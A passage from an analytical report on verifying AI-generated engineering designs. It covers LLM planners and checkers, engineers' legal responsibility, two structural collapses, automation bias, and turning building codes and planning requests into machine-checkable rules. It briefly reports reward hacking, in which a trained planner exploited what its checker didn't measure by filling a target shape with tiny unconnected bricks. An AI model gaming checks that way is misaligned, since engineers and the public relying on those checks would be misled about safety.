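| Logistics | 49.3% | 100% | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| Blocksworld, misleading names | 33.3% | 100% | 97.0% | 97.3% |
| Logistics, obscured names | 7.3% | 100% | 97.5% | 97.3% |

The pipeline greatly improved GPT-5.4's results but barely changed Gemini-3-flash's. On the hardest Sokoban problems, it lowered Gemini-3-flash's success rate from 76% to 68% and the older Gemini-2.5-flash's from 78% to 20%. One likely reason is that the model has to translate the puzzle into PDDL, and a translation error makes it fail a problem it could have solved directly.

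It brought little or no gain to either model on scheduling tasks, such as finding a meeting time. These tasks require a combination of choices that satisfies all the constraints at once, so they are less like planning a long series of actions.

The gap between the two models is hard to interpret. GPT-5.4 did poorly on small problems, although the older GPT-5 solved many much larger ones in Corrêa's test, so the settings may have contributed. GPT-5-mini, another language model, graded the answers against reference solutions, and its scores for the same answers varied by up to 12 percentage points. That variation is too small to explain GPT-5.4's gains but larger than the differences for Gemini-3-flash.

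The case for a pipeline is clearer with smaller models. *EvoPlan* (2026) reports that the success rate of direct planning by language models fell to 0% on Blocksworld problems with renamed terms. Its pipeline, built on a model that can run on a company's own computers, solved 74–79% of the renamed problems and 99.7% of those with the usual names.

These results support dropping some of the help that symbolic software gives during planning, at least for models that no longer need it, but not dropping the final check, which is a separate job.

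### Average quality and the worst case

Training clearly improves the average design. PhyCAD's results show what this is worth with and without a final check:

| Qwen3-4B | Share of faulty designs without a final check | Attempts per accepted design with one |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 99.3% | 135 |
| After imitation | 63.4% | 2.7 |
| After reinforcement learning | 44.3% | 1.8 |

With a final check, as in LLM-Modulo, the model's quality affects only the cost. Training makes the process about 75 times cheaper, which could decide whether anyone uses it at all. Without the check, training still leaves almost half the designs faulty. (Even the accepted designs have passed only the checker's own measurements, and PhyCAD's stress measure ignores the most highly stressed 1% of the material.)

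A higher average can also hide a sharp drop in one kind of task. In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on ten PDDL domains, and in one version used VAL's verdicts as the reward. This raised the average share of valid plans to 78.1%, from 72.2% with imitation alone in the same text format. Blocksworld improved from 4% to 92%, but Parking fell from 62% to 14%. Someone who saw only the average could have switched to the new planner and stopped checking its plans, even though far fewer of its Parking plans were valid.

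In two domains absent from training, every version of the model scored 0%. The plans rarely broke a precondition, but they wandered or looped without reaching the goal. The model had apparently learned which steps are permissible, but not how to make progress in an unfamiliar problem. Corrêa's results show that much larger models transfer their skills far better than this very small one. But many firms will want a small, cheap planner for their own products, and such a planner can fail in this way when the product changes.

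The same problem arises when the rules change. All of PhyCAD's tasks use one steel, one size of force and one way of holding the part. An engineer can switch the checker to aluminium by entering a new stiffness, density and set of limits. The planner may need thousands of new training tasks, and nobody knows whether it has adapted until somebody tests it with a checker. The same applies when a country tightens a deflection limit.

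Training on solvable problems alone may also leave a planner unprepared for impossible requests. PhyCAD derives every task from a part that already meets the limits, and Belcamino and colleagues generated only solvable problems, so neither planner was trained on cases where the correct answer is that no design exists. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) found that four older general-purpose models recognised an unsolvable problem in only 32 of 360 trials. Newer models are probably better at this, but a high success rate on solvable problems doesn't show that they are.

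A planner trained against a checker may learn to exploit what the checker doesn't measure. When Xu and colleagues trained STABLE without the rewards for interlocking and connection, it filled the target shape with many tiny bricks. Its shape score rose to 0.98, but only 2% of the structures were fully connected.

Engineers could still use a trained planner by itself where mistakes do little harm, for example to sketch ten early options that they will analyse later anyway. For load-bearing construction and other safety-critical work, Xu and colleagues themselves advise against using such designs without expert verification.

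## The view that a responsible engineer must decide

Experts already verify safety-critical designs as a normal part of engineering. A named engineer decides whether the calculations and software results are good enough and is responsible for that decision. People who hold this view also use checkers, but they treat a pass as evidence and leave the decision to the engineer.

Proponents of this view argue that a pass means little, because a checker that accepts the IPE 270 floor beam has tested only a simplified model of it. Someone who knows the building must therefore determine whether the load is right and whether the floor carries brittle tiles.

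### Proofs about models

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, made the general argument in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985). He begins with a false alarm in October 1960, when an American warning system reported a massive Soviet missile attack. Its radar in Greenland had detected the rising moon, which the designers had not thought of when they specified how the system should respond.

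Cantwell Smith explains that a program works with a model that leaves out almost everything about the world, but its results take effect in the world itself. A proof of correctness shows that the program agrees with its specification. It doesn't show that either one fits the world, because both are descriptions that people wrote, and both can leave out something that matters.

Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification*, drew a different distinction, between algorithms and running programs. Mathematicians can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a running program is a physical process whose behaviour also depends on the machine. Fetzer concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility".

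In design checking, the computer is a smaller concern than the designed object, which is also physical. The formula for a beam's deflection follows with certainty from assumptions about the material and supports, but nobody can prove that a particular piece of steel in a particular wall satisfies those assumptions.

In 1979 De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued against program verification, saying that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process and that program verifiers had no equivalent. A reader with ten years' experience of statistical software agreed in a *Letter to the Editor* (1979). The reader couldn't recall a case where a proof of correctness would have been useful, and divided software errors into faults in the program and faults in the specification. An unsound checker is the first kind of fault, and a coverage gap is the second.

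### Accidents without a broken part

Nancy Leveson, a system safety expert at MIT, extends the argument to whole systems. In the *STPA Handbook*, she writes that accidents can result from unsafe interactions between components even when no component has failed.

A harmless case from Washington State shows how this happens. A car rental company fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Drivers took the cars onto a ferry and switched off the engines. When the ferry moved, the devices disabled the cars, and nobody could drive them off at the other end. The cars, the devices and the ferry all worked as intended, so a separate check of each would have found nothing wrong.

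Engineers who check a design part by part can miss the same kind of error. Leveson's training material *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* attributes most software-related accidents to flawed requirements, such as wrong assumptions about how the controlled equipment works.

Leveson's remedy requires more than an engineer's signature. Engineers using her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), look for hazards while the design is still a concept, so that they can write the missing safety requirements before anyone checks the design against them. *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems* also treats human decisions and organisational culture as parts of the system, which makes the responsible engineer one more component whose interactions can go wrong.

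### How formal-methods researchers replied

Fetzer's article provoked angry letters. *Editorial Process Verification* objected that he had misrepresented the field, because program verification had never aimed at an absolute guarantee. Fetzer insisted that he had always accepted verification as a branch of applied mathematics. These clarifications left the two sides fairly close. A proof supports the conditional claim that a program will do what its specification requires if the machine and the world behave as the model describes.

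They still differed on how useful the conditional is. It is very useful for a checker of engineering designs because it rules out a large class of errors each time the software runs, so the engineer can spend time on the load assumptions instead of the arithmetic. This fits Ammann's expectation that trust will concentrate in specifications and assumptions.

A better reply is that the argument also counts against engineers, because they too reason with simplified models. An engineer who has never thought of the moon will miss it just as the software did. Defenders of the engineer can answer that a person isn't confined to one model. An engineer can telephone the client, visit the site, or notice that a drawing looks odd without knowing which rule it breaks.

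That answer shows what an engineer could do. Cantwell Smith, Fetzer and Leveson give good reasons to think that no checker can settle whether a design is safe, but it doesn't follow that the engineer who decides will be right. That depends on how reviewers behave and on the institutions around them.

### The engineer in responsible charge

In the United States, a licensed engineer puts their seal on the final drawings of a building or bridge. The law then treats that engineer as "in responsible charge" of the design. *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board's report on a bridge in Miami, quotes Florida's definition of the term. Under it, the engineer must personally make any decision that could affect public safety, or review and approve it before anyone carries it out. This includes considering the alternatives.

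The last requirement, considering alternatives, is hard to meet with AI-generated designs. In the structural framework of Luo and colleagues, the software compares three variants and keeps the one with the highest score. A planner with an action mask never proposes the forbidden options. An engineer reviewing the final design can't consider the alternatives unless the software records them.

Some states treat sealing work without controlling it as professional misconduct. Rules published by the Wisconsin Legislature, for example, prohibit "mere assumption" of responsibility for work without control of it. An engineer who seals a planner's output after only glancing at a list of passed checks would be at risk under such a rule.

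Licensing bodies have so far applied these principles to AI without changing them much. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), whose members are the US licensing boards, adopted a position statement in 2025, which the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors' *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026) reproduces. Under the statement, licensed engineers keep ultimate responsibility, must not use AI to work outside their competence, and must independently check AI output before using it. They should also document the methods, data sources and assumptions behind the output.

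The Idaho board sent the statement to its licensees in January 2026 because it had noticed a national increase in AI-generated plans and technical analyses. It added that the statement was not yet part of Idaho law. The statement does not specify what counts as an independent check, so an engineer who runs the design through separate software has arguably made one, even without looking at the design.

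In NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026), Chantell Cornett, a public member of Arizona's licensing board, writes that complaint investigators should ask whether AI was the right tool, whether the engineer used and supervised it properly, and whether the engineer accepted full responsibility for the result. She thinks whether the engineer used AI at all is the wrong question. She recommends that firms start with scheduling, summaries and other office work before they use AI on anything an engineer will seal, though many firms have probably gone further already. These are her own views, not NCEES policy.

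The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) would extend responsibility beyond the engineer who seals the design. It wants the people who develop, deploy or oversee AI systems that directly affect public safety to meet the same standards as licensed engineers. That would presumably include the programmers who write a checker's rules, who often need no licence now.

### Independent checking and qualified tools

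Riskier structures need more than one engineer's judgement. According to the NTSB, Florida requires bridges of unusual or complex design to be verified by a firm with no other role in the project. The firm must use different programs and processes from the designer's, then certify under seal that the plans comply. The idea is that two teams working separately are unlikely to make the same mistake.

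Aviation and car manufacturing also have procedures for qualifying the software tools that engineers use. In aviation, DO-330 sets out how to qualify a tool, meaning how to show by documented requirements and tests that it can be trusted for a particular use. A tool needs qualification when it replaces or reduces some required activity and nobody verifies its output. There are five levels, and the strictest applies to tools that could put an error into the most critical flight software. A checking tool can only miss existing errors, so it usually gets one of the two lowest levels. It gets the higher of those two if engineers use its results to skip other checks on critical software.

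This difference favours combining a learned planner with a checker, because a checker with forty rules is much easier to qualify than a language model. If nobody reviewed its output, a language model that designed safety-critical parts would count as a tool that can insert errors, and it's hard to see how anyone would write testable requirements for everything it might produce.

ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronic systems in cars, asks two questions about a tool. The first is whether a malfunction could introduce an error into a safety-related product or let one through. If so, the second is how likely it is that something else in the process would prevent or detect the malfunction:

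| Confidence in prevention or detection | Tool confidence level | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | Not needed |
| Medium | 2 | Needed |
| Low | 3 | Needed, with stricter methods for the most critical products |

Suppose a company applied this table to a program that checks beam deflections. If an engineer recalculates every beam, the program is at level 1 and needs no qualification. If nobody checks the results again, it is at level 3. Because good human review substitutes for evidence about the tool, the company needs to know how good its review is.

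Qualification also has the limit that Cantwell Smith identified, because it shows only that a tool meets the requirements written for it.

### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, two walkways in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed and killed 114 people. Marshall, Pfrang and colleagues investigated the collapse for the National Bureau of Standards and established its cause in *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982).

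The fourth-floor walkway hung directly above the second-floor one. In the original design, six long steel rods ran from the roof through the beams of the upper walkway and down to the lower one. Under each beam, a nut and washer on the rod held the beam up. The steel fabricator proposed using two sets of shorter rods instead, one to hang the upper walkway from the roof and the other to hang the lower walkway from the upper one.

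If each walkway puts a load P on each rod, the change looks like this:

| | Original design | As built |
|---|---|---|
| Load in the rod above the upper walkway | 2P | 2P |
| Load on the nut under the upper walkway's beam | P | 2P |

The upper rods carry the same load in both versions, because both walkways still hang from the roof. But the lower walkway now hangs from the beams of the upper one, so the load on the upper connections doubles. Someone who checked only the load in the upper rods would find no difference between the two designs.

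Marshall and colleagues calculated that even the original connection had only about 60% of the strength expected under the city's building code. It would still have held on the night of the collapse, but after the change, the walkways could barely carry their own weight.

The shop drawings with the change carried the review stamps of the contractor, the structural engineer and the architect, but the later disciplinary case showed that those stamps meant little. In the appeal court's opinion, *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors*, Smith (1988) recounts that a technician at the engineering firm noticed the change from one rod to two and questioned it. Daniel Duncan, the project engineer, replied that it was "basically the same as the one rod concept". An architect also asked whether the new arrangement was sound, and Duncan said it was, although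 he had not done the calculations.

Nobody else had designed the connection either. Duncan testified that he had expected the fabricator to do it, while the fabricator thought the engineer's drawings showed a finished design. This resembles the accidents Leveson describes, since each firm did what it thought was its job and believed the connection was the other's responsibility.

The engineers had a second chance when the owner paid them to recheck the whole atrium after part of its roof collapsed during construction. They reported that the suspended walkways were satisfactory, but they had checked only the roof steel.

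The board revoked the licences of Duncan and of Jack Gillum, whose seal was on the structural drawings, and the courts upheld its decision. According to STRUCTURE magazine's *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited*, the appeal court found that Gillum had failed to make sure the designs were sound before he sealed them. The seal made it easy to decide whom to hold responsible, but it didn't ensure that anyone calculated the strength of the connection.

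Software that applied the building code to every connection would have rejected this one, whether it used the long rods or the short ones. But a checker built from the standard tables might have had no rule for it. Judge Smith's opinion describes it as a "special" connection, for which the steel industry's manual lacked some of the necessary information. The case is therefore clearer evidence against careless human review than for checkers.

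### The Florida International University bridge

The bridge in the NTSB's report crossed an eight-lane road in Miami. On 15 March 2018, during construction, its 174-foot main span fell onto traffic and killed six people. An outside firm had reviewed and certified the design.

The span was a concrete truss with a single row of diagonal members along its centre. At the north end, a diagonal called member 11 met the deck at about 32 degrees, so it pushed outward along the deck as well as down on it. Friction and steel bars had to keep the joint from sliding.

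The designers, FIGG Bridge Engineers, made two large errors in this joint. The first was underestimating the sliding force. FIGG had four computer models of the bridge. For the design, it used results that put the force at less than 1,000 kips (a kip is 1,000 pounds of force), although another of its models gave about 2,000. After the collapse, four separate models by the Federal Highway Administration gave between 1,806 and 1,846 kips. NTSB could not find out why FIGG had ignored its higher figure.

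The second error was in calculating the joint's strength. Designers normally multiply the weight of a structure by a safety factor, 1.25 in this case. But weight also strengthened this joint by pressing its two surfaces together and increasing the friction. When calculating that friction, the designer should assume less weight, with a factor of 0.90. FIGG used 1.25, which made the joint look stronger than it was. The design provided 4.8 square inches of steel across the joint, and the highway administration calculated that it needed about 13 more.

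The reviewer, Louis Berger, first bid $110,000 for a review that included the joints. After FIGG received lower bids from other firms, Louis Berger cut its price to $61,000 and its schedule from ten weeks to seven, but kept the same scope on paper. Its engineer then built an independent finite element model in a different program, as the rules required, but modelled only the completed structure and left out the joints and the stages of construction. He told investigators that he had suggested analysing the joints, but that the budget and time didn't allow it. The firm certified under seal that the plans complied with all the requirements.

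It wasn't qualified for this kind of bridge either. The Florida Department of Transportation had turned down its application in 2013, but the department's website listed the firm as qualified because of a data error, and FIGG relied on that listing.

NTSB named the inadequate review as a contributing cause. It also found that the state's manual did not specifically require reviewers to check the forces at every joint, and concluded that such a requirement might have prevented the collapse. The human review had the same kind of coverage gap that a checker can have, and NTSB proposed the same fix, which was to add the missing test.

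The events before the collapse are harder to reconcile with the hope that people will notice what a rule misses. Cracks appeared at the joint weeks earlier and grew until they were more than 40 times wider than engineers usually accept in reinforced concrete. The designer, the builder, the inspectors, the university and the state all knew about the cracks and attended a meeting about them on the morning of the collapse, but nobody closed the road.

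FIGG decided to retighten the steel rods inside member 11 without an independent review of the plan. Because of the member's angle, tightening the rods added about 1.6 units of sliding force for each unit of clamping force. The joint failed during the work.

### How often reviewers find errors

Investigators study designs that collapsed, and a review that catches an error seldom leads to a public report. The two collapses therefore show how review can fail, but not how often it does. The reviewers in both cases also skipped the calculation that mattered, so neither case shows what a diligent reviewer would have found.

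Experiments give some idea of how well people find errors, though the best-known ones didn't test engineering designs. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (1999), Panko had students search a spreadsheet for errors he had planted. Individuals found 63% of them on average, and groups of three found 83%. If three people missed errors independently, all three would miss only 0.37³, or about 5%, and the group would find 95%. The lower result suggests that the students tended to overlook the same errors, probably because some were harder to see. Engineers do many of their calculations in spreadsheets, so the comparison is plausible, although experienced engineers should do better than students.

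People may also rely on a checker's verdict instead of looking for errors themselves, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured it with a simulated flight task in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Some participants had a computer aid that usually alerted them to events but sometimes missed one. They responded to 59% of the events it missed, compared with 97% for participants without the aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, participants followed it about 65% of the time, even though other instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

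The participants were students watching gauges under time pressure, and an engineer who could lose a licence has more reason to be careful. The percentages won't carry over to design review, but the mechanism probably will, since a silent alarm and an empty list of violations both suggest there is nothing to find. Computer results have falsely reassured whole design teams before, as with the Sleipner A oil platform and the roof of the Hartford arena.

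### Whether people and checkers miss the same errors

A second check is most valuable when it fails independently of the first. The share of faulty designs that get past both is

P(checker misses) × P(reviewer misses, given that the checker missed).

Suppose a checker accepts 5 of every 100 faulty designs, and a reviewer working alone misses 40% of faults. If the two fail independently, two of the 100 faulty designs get through. If the reviewer misses 80% of the faults that the checker has already passed, four get through, and the review has removed only one. (These figures are invented. Nobody seems to have measured the real ones for engineering design.)

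There are several reasons to expect the second case. The checker has already removed the easy errors. The reviewer often works from the same written requirements as the checker, so a load missing from the brief is missing for both. Using a different program doesn't guarantee a different result either. In Miami, Louis Berger did not repeat FIGG's mistakes, but its model left out the joint where FIGG had made them. A pass from the software also gives a busy reviewer a reason to stop early.

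Some errors, though, are hard for a checker to catch and easy for a person. Almost anyone looking at the earlier mounting plate would see that its hole breaks out through the side, even if no rule covered it. A client who walks through the plans may mention the tiles. The technician in Kansas City noticed the change in the rods without a rule prompting him, and a short calculation would have confirmed his suspicion. Human review is probably most independent of the checker for errors like these, which are visible in a drawing or depend on what the client wants. A reviewer is unlikely to catch a wrong force deep inside a joint without calculating it.

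Firms can make the two checks more independent by giving the reviewer the client's original request and having them list the ways the design could fail and make a rough calculation before they see the checker's verdict. The verdict then can't influence that work. This kind of review takes time, which Louis Berger's engineer lacked. Engineers are likely to be short of time wherever a planner produces designs faster than they can read them, and a firm under that pressure may be tempted to count the checker's pass as the review.

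## Can a standard be turned into rules a machine can run?

A firm that counts a checker's pass as its review trusts whoever turned the standard into code. Three of the four views depend on that translation. People who leave the decision to an engineer think part of a standard can't be translated. Most of the evidence comes from buildings, where researchers have worked on the problem for over forty years.

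### The history of automatic building checks

Automatic checks usually run on a building information model (BIM), a three-dimensional model in which every wall, door and stair also carries data such as its type and material. Eastman, Lee and colleagues (2009), in *Automatic rule-based checking of building designs*, compared five industrial systems that read such models, and divided the work into four stages:

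1. Interpret the rule, which means turning the regulation's text into logic.
2. Prepare the building model so that it contains the data the rule needs.
3. Run the rule on the model.
4. Report the results.

Computers handle the third and fourth stages well. In *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems*, Shi, Dang and colleagues (2026) consider the first stage, interpreting the rules, the main difficulty. Solihin and Eastman (2016) describe interpreting a rule as finding out its intent and collecting what experts know about it, and complain that researchers have often neglected this step.

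Governments ran into the same difficulty. Singapore built an early checking system, CORENET e-PlanCheck, but people had to write its rules by hand. South Korea's KBimCode also relies on experts to convert the building code into scripts. A Norwegian project from 2009 proposed six steps for translating a rule. Before anyone writes the logic, someone assesses whether a computer can evaluate the rule, and a committee reviews that assessment. This seems wise because it lets officials leave a rule out instead of forcing it into code.

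In *ARCHER*, Anand, Tan and colleagues (2026), who work for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describe compliance checking in the country as still largely manual and costly, with thousands of rules for projects to satisfy.

### A parking space of 2.4 m by 4.8 m

Anand and colleagues use a very simple rule to show where the trouble starts: each parking space must be 2.4 m wide and 4.8 m long. Before anyone measures a space, an expert has to decide which objects the rule covers. In their version, the decisions are:

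- If the object's type or the name of its storey is invalid, the checker raises an alert and the designer corrects the model.
- If the space is on level 1 or above, it is exempt.
- If either dimension is 10 m or more, a person has to look at it, because somebody has probably mislabelled something.
- Any other space passes or fails on its dimensions.

The one-sentence rule leaves all of this out, so a check coded from that sentence alone would reject small spaces on the exempt floors and accept a 30 m loading yard mislabelled as a parking space.

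The expert's decisions still don't settle how to measure the space. Anand and colleagues compare four reasonable methods:

| Space in the model | Stored dimensions | Stored dimensions, or geometry if absent | Outline from above | Smallest enclosing rectangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangular, stored data correct | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Stored data out of date | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right |
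| Painted lines with no enclosed area | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Skewed or not rectangular | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Column intrudes into the space | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

Suppose a space is 4.8 m long but narrows from 2.4 m at one end to 2.1 m at the other. Its smallest enclosing rectangle is 2.4 m by 4.8 m, so the last method gives a false accept. Another of the paper's test cases is a space 5.05 m long on a floor that slopes at 25 degrees. Its outline from above is only about 4.6 m long, so a checker using that outline would wrongly reject it.

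A more precise rule would have to specify the method in terms that most building experts don't use. The programmer may not know what the rule is for, and the person who does often can't read the code.

The paper prints one complete checker, nearly 400 lines of Python for motorcycle spaces, which must be at least 1.2 m by 2.5 m. The code takes the space's outline as seen from above and measures the smallest rectangle around it, so it has both weaknesses. On the same slope, it would reject a space 2.6 m long because its outline is only 2.36 m long. It also accepts dimensions up to 5 mm below the minimum. An official who read only the two minimum dimensions wouldn't know about this harmless tolerance.

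### Exceptions, editions and missing data

Many clauses depend on other clauses. If a rule begins "except as permitted in section 9", the programmer has to code section 9 too, and an amendment to section 9 changes both rules. *Large Language Model-Driven Code Compliance Checking in Building Information Modeling* (Madireddy, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists such cross-references among the main obstacles, along with ambiguous wording and frequent changes to building codes. ARCHER avoids the problem by treating each rule separately, so it can't detect contradictions between rules.

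The same standard can also exist in several versions. Wan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Building Code Review*, note that American jurisdictions adopt different editions of the energy codes and add their own amendments. Even the metric and imperial versions of one edition can differ. In one standard, a threshold of 25,000 square feet (about 2,323 m²) appears as 2,300 m² in the metric version, so a building of 2,310 m² is over the metric threshold but under the imperial one.

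Missing data can also change a verdict. The motorcycle checker exempts covered parking, so it has to look up whether the surrounding space is covered. If that field is blank, the checker raises an alert. If the programmer had made "covered" the default, the checker would have exempted every space with a blank field without raising an alert. Madireddy and colleagues point out that users of existing systems often have to fill in missing information by hand before a check can start, which is slow and introduces new errors.

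### A clause that calls for judgement

Suppose a building code requires that "habitable rooms shall have adequate natural ventilation where practicable" (invented wording, but of a type designers will recognise). A programmer has to replace three expressions in this rule with something a computer can evaluate.

The code probably defines "habitable room" elsewhere. But the building model may label a room "study/bed 3", and somebody has to decide whether that room counts as habitable.

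To check for "adequate" ventilation, a programmer has to replace the word with a number, for example by requiring windows that open to at least 5% of the floor area. A room could then pass with a window that nobody will open because it faces a motorway, while a room with 4.8% and a breeze from two sides would fail.

"Where practicable" is the hardest phrase to turn into a rule, because it depends on things outside the design model, such as cost or a neighbour's wall. If the programmer leaves the phrase out, the checker will be stricter than the law. If the designer can claim the exemption by ticking a box, a learned planner can tick it too. The remaining option is to pass the case to a person. ARCHER has a separate verdict for this, "manual check", and treats it as a legitimate result instead of a software failure.

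*Towards an automated AI-based framework for floor plan compliance checks* (Gautam, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which Australian researchers turned three states' apartment policies into 122 measures. Assistants with architectural training applied the measures by hand to 172 buildings. They inferred cross-ventilation from the layout and the positions of windows and balconies, and gave partial scores for partial compliance. Partial scores are useful for comparing policies, but a checker that must accept or reject a design also needs a pass mark, which is another decision the policy leaves open.

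Numeric standards also have advantages. Gautam and colleagues cite a comparison of ten buildings in Melbourne and Sydney that suggested measurable standards produce more consistent apartments than discretionary ones. The sample is small, but the result is plausible. When a regulator replaces "adequate" with 5% after public consultation, people can criticise that policy decision, but if a programmer or a language model chooses the 5%, probably nobody will notice the decision.

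Anand and colleagues argue that no program can completely close the gap between what regulations require and what code can check. Regulations often concern a function, such as whether a person can get past without obstruction, while a program calculates boxes, distances and overlaps. Designers can model the same layout in endlessly many ways, so extending the code to cover one more still leaves others uncovered. But a regulator could reduce the problem considerably by prescribing how designers must model each kind of object.

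### What language models add

Language models can now write much of the code. Madireddy and colleagues used several models to turn building codes into Python scripts that run inside Revit, a common BIM program. They tried the system on a house and an office building, and call it semi-automated because people still take part.

Wan and colleagues tried two ways of using a model. In one, it retrieves passages from the energy code and judges compliance itself. In the other, it collects the inputs and sends them to COMcheck, the US Department of Energy's own checking software. Asked for the lighting allowance of a 500 m² bank, the second system returned 3,019 W. They prefer the second approach, with good reason, because the department has already translated the rules into software. However, the model can still send the wrong building type or edition of the code, and the paper demonstrates compliance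 checks but doesn't report an error rate.

Shi and colleagues trained a small model on regulations from Singapore paired with experts' working scripts, keeping 68 of the 732 pairs for testing. The model writes only an outline of the checking program, with the names of its functions and their inputs, and a programmer fills in the rest. Reinforcement learning made the outlines up to 21.3% closer in structure to the experts' than imitation alone did. But structural similarity doesn't show how often the finished checkers would be right, because a function with the right name, such as "check_width", can later receive the wrong limit.

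ARCHER provides the most useful error rates because it compares the verdicts of generated checkers with the correct results. For each of ten rules, experts wrote out the logic and labelled the objects in a building model with the correct results. One language-model agent planned the checker's code, another wrote it, and a third ran it and compared its verdicts with the labels, for up to 30 rounds. The researchers then tested the checkers on new models with 270 labelled objects, including traps such as the sloping parking space.

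| Language model | Correct verdicts, complete system | Average cost per rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.6% | $4.59 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 95.4% | $1.20 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 91.3% | $4.00 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, compressed | 55.6% | $0.56 |

The average over the four models was 85.0%, compared with 46.8% when a single agent wrote the code without seeing any labelled model. The score also counts an object as an error if the checker skips it, which is right because someone reading a list of violations can't tell a skipped object from a compliant one.

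Some rules were much harder than others. Across all models and set-ups, the average was 80% for car parking spaces but 49% for a rule about sewers, where the checker has to work out from geometry alone which pipes connect which manholes.

The 97.6% figure is probably somewhat too high. The researchers scored the best version of the code from each run, but in practice nobody would have the test labels needed to identify it. The figure also combines false accepts with false alarms, which have very different consequences. The experts had interpreted the rules before the agents started, so the test mainly measures programming. Models newer than GPT-5.5 will probably program even better. They could also draft the interpretation, but somebody would have to confirm that it matched the regulation's intent.

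The labelled examples are perhaps the best idea in the system, because an official who can't read Python can still look at twenty parking spaces and say which should pass. The method catches only the errors that the examples reveal, so someone has to think to include cases such as a space with a sloping floor.

### Translations that can be solved but are wrong

The same problem arises when a language model translates a request into PDDL, the input language for automated planners. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 145,918 text descriptions paired with correct PDDL versions. Each model received the domain and had to write only a file with the objects, the initial state and the goal. Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1% were well formed and 94.4% could be solved by a planner, but only 24.8% were correct. About three-quarters of the solvable files therefore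 described a different problem from the one in the text.

A plan validator can't catch a requirement that is missing from the translated goal. Suppose a customer wants bolts in both holes of a plate, but the translated goal mentions only one. The planner finds a valid plan for one bolt, and the validator accepts it.

A systematic review by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, calls specification the bottleneck in making agents' plans safe, and gives 24.8% to 34.2% as the range of correct translations on one benchmark. The reviewers also give most of their main findings the lowest grade of certainty and expect further studies to produce quite different figures. Later studies did:

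| Study and method | Model | Passed the automatic checks | Matched the reference task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuo, one attempt | GPT-4o | 94.4% | 24.8% |
| Rosa, *Planetarium* tasks | GPT-4.1 mini | 58.3% | 41.7% |
| Rosa, tasks with numbers or durations | GPT-4.1 mini | 73.3% | 6.7% |
| Zhang, translation then planner | GPT-4o | 35.5% | 28.3% |
| Zhang, trained on solver success alone | Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8% | 25.6% |
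| Zhang, complete method | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.8% | 66.3% |

The rows use different tasks and definitions of a match, so only comparisons within a study mean much. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) gave the model one worked example and up to three attempts. Their automatic checks included a planner, the validator VAL and a second language-model call that acted as a critic. The 6.7% reflects a strict comparison, which rejects any file that doesn't reproduce the reference's structure, even if the file is a reasonable version of the task. The general pattern was the same with the stronger GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, as acceptance was often high and matches varied more.

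Rosa and colleagues also compared the critic's verdicts with their own reading of 24 translations. The two agreed on 13, little better than chance. The critic accepted 12 translations, three of them wrong, and rejected eight that were right. Wrong objections can evidently lead a model to spoil a good translation. In another set of tasks, the repair loop raised acceptance slightly, from 40.0% to 41.7%, but lowered matches with the reference from 66.7% to 56.7%.

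In *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested whether solvable translations kept the original task. They had the model write the domain as well as the problem. With GPT-4o, 20.4% of the solvable translations had changed the task, for example by weakening the goal or leaving out a constraint. For a small model trained only to produce solvable files, the share was 35.7%. The small model solved more problems than GPT-4o but got fewer right, so anyone comparing them only by the solver's results would have chosen the worse translator. Their full method, which also trains the model to judge and repair its translations, reduced the share to 6.4%.

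Some requests have no correct translation. The earlier workshop domain, for example, cannot express "the bolt must not rattle" because it has no diameters. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) collected 90 goals from employees of a company that tests video games. They selected the goals so that the available PDDL domain could express exactly half, and the right response to the other 45 was to refuse. Six models from 2025 responded correctly to 92–96% of the 90 goals.

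Each model still translated two to four of the 45 impossible goals. An earlier prompt, without examples of why a goal might be impossible, led to many more of these errors. They are particularly bad for engineering, because the customer asks for a bolt that doesn't rattle, receives a plan that passes every check, and has no reason to suspect that the software dropped the request.

These results are much better than GPT-4o's 24.8%, but the task was easier. The models translated only the goal, with the domain and objects supplied, and an expert could accept any correct wording. This is a good argument for having a language model write a small part of the specification and taking the rest from data already checked.

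### Why a correctness test needs a reference

Two PDDL files can look different but describe the same problem. Suppose a planner has three blocks and must put A on B and B on C. One file lists those two facts as the goal, and another adds that C is on the table. The two goals are equivalent because C must be on the table if A is on B and B is on C.

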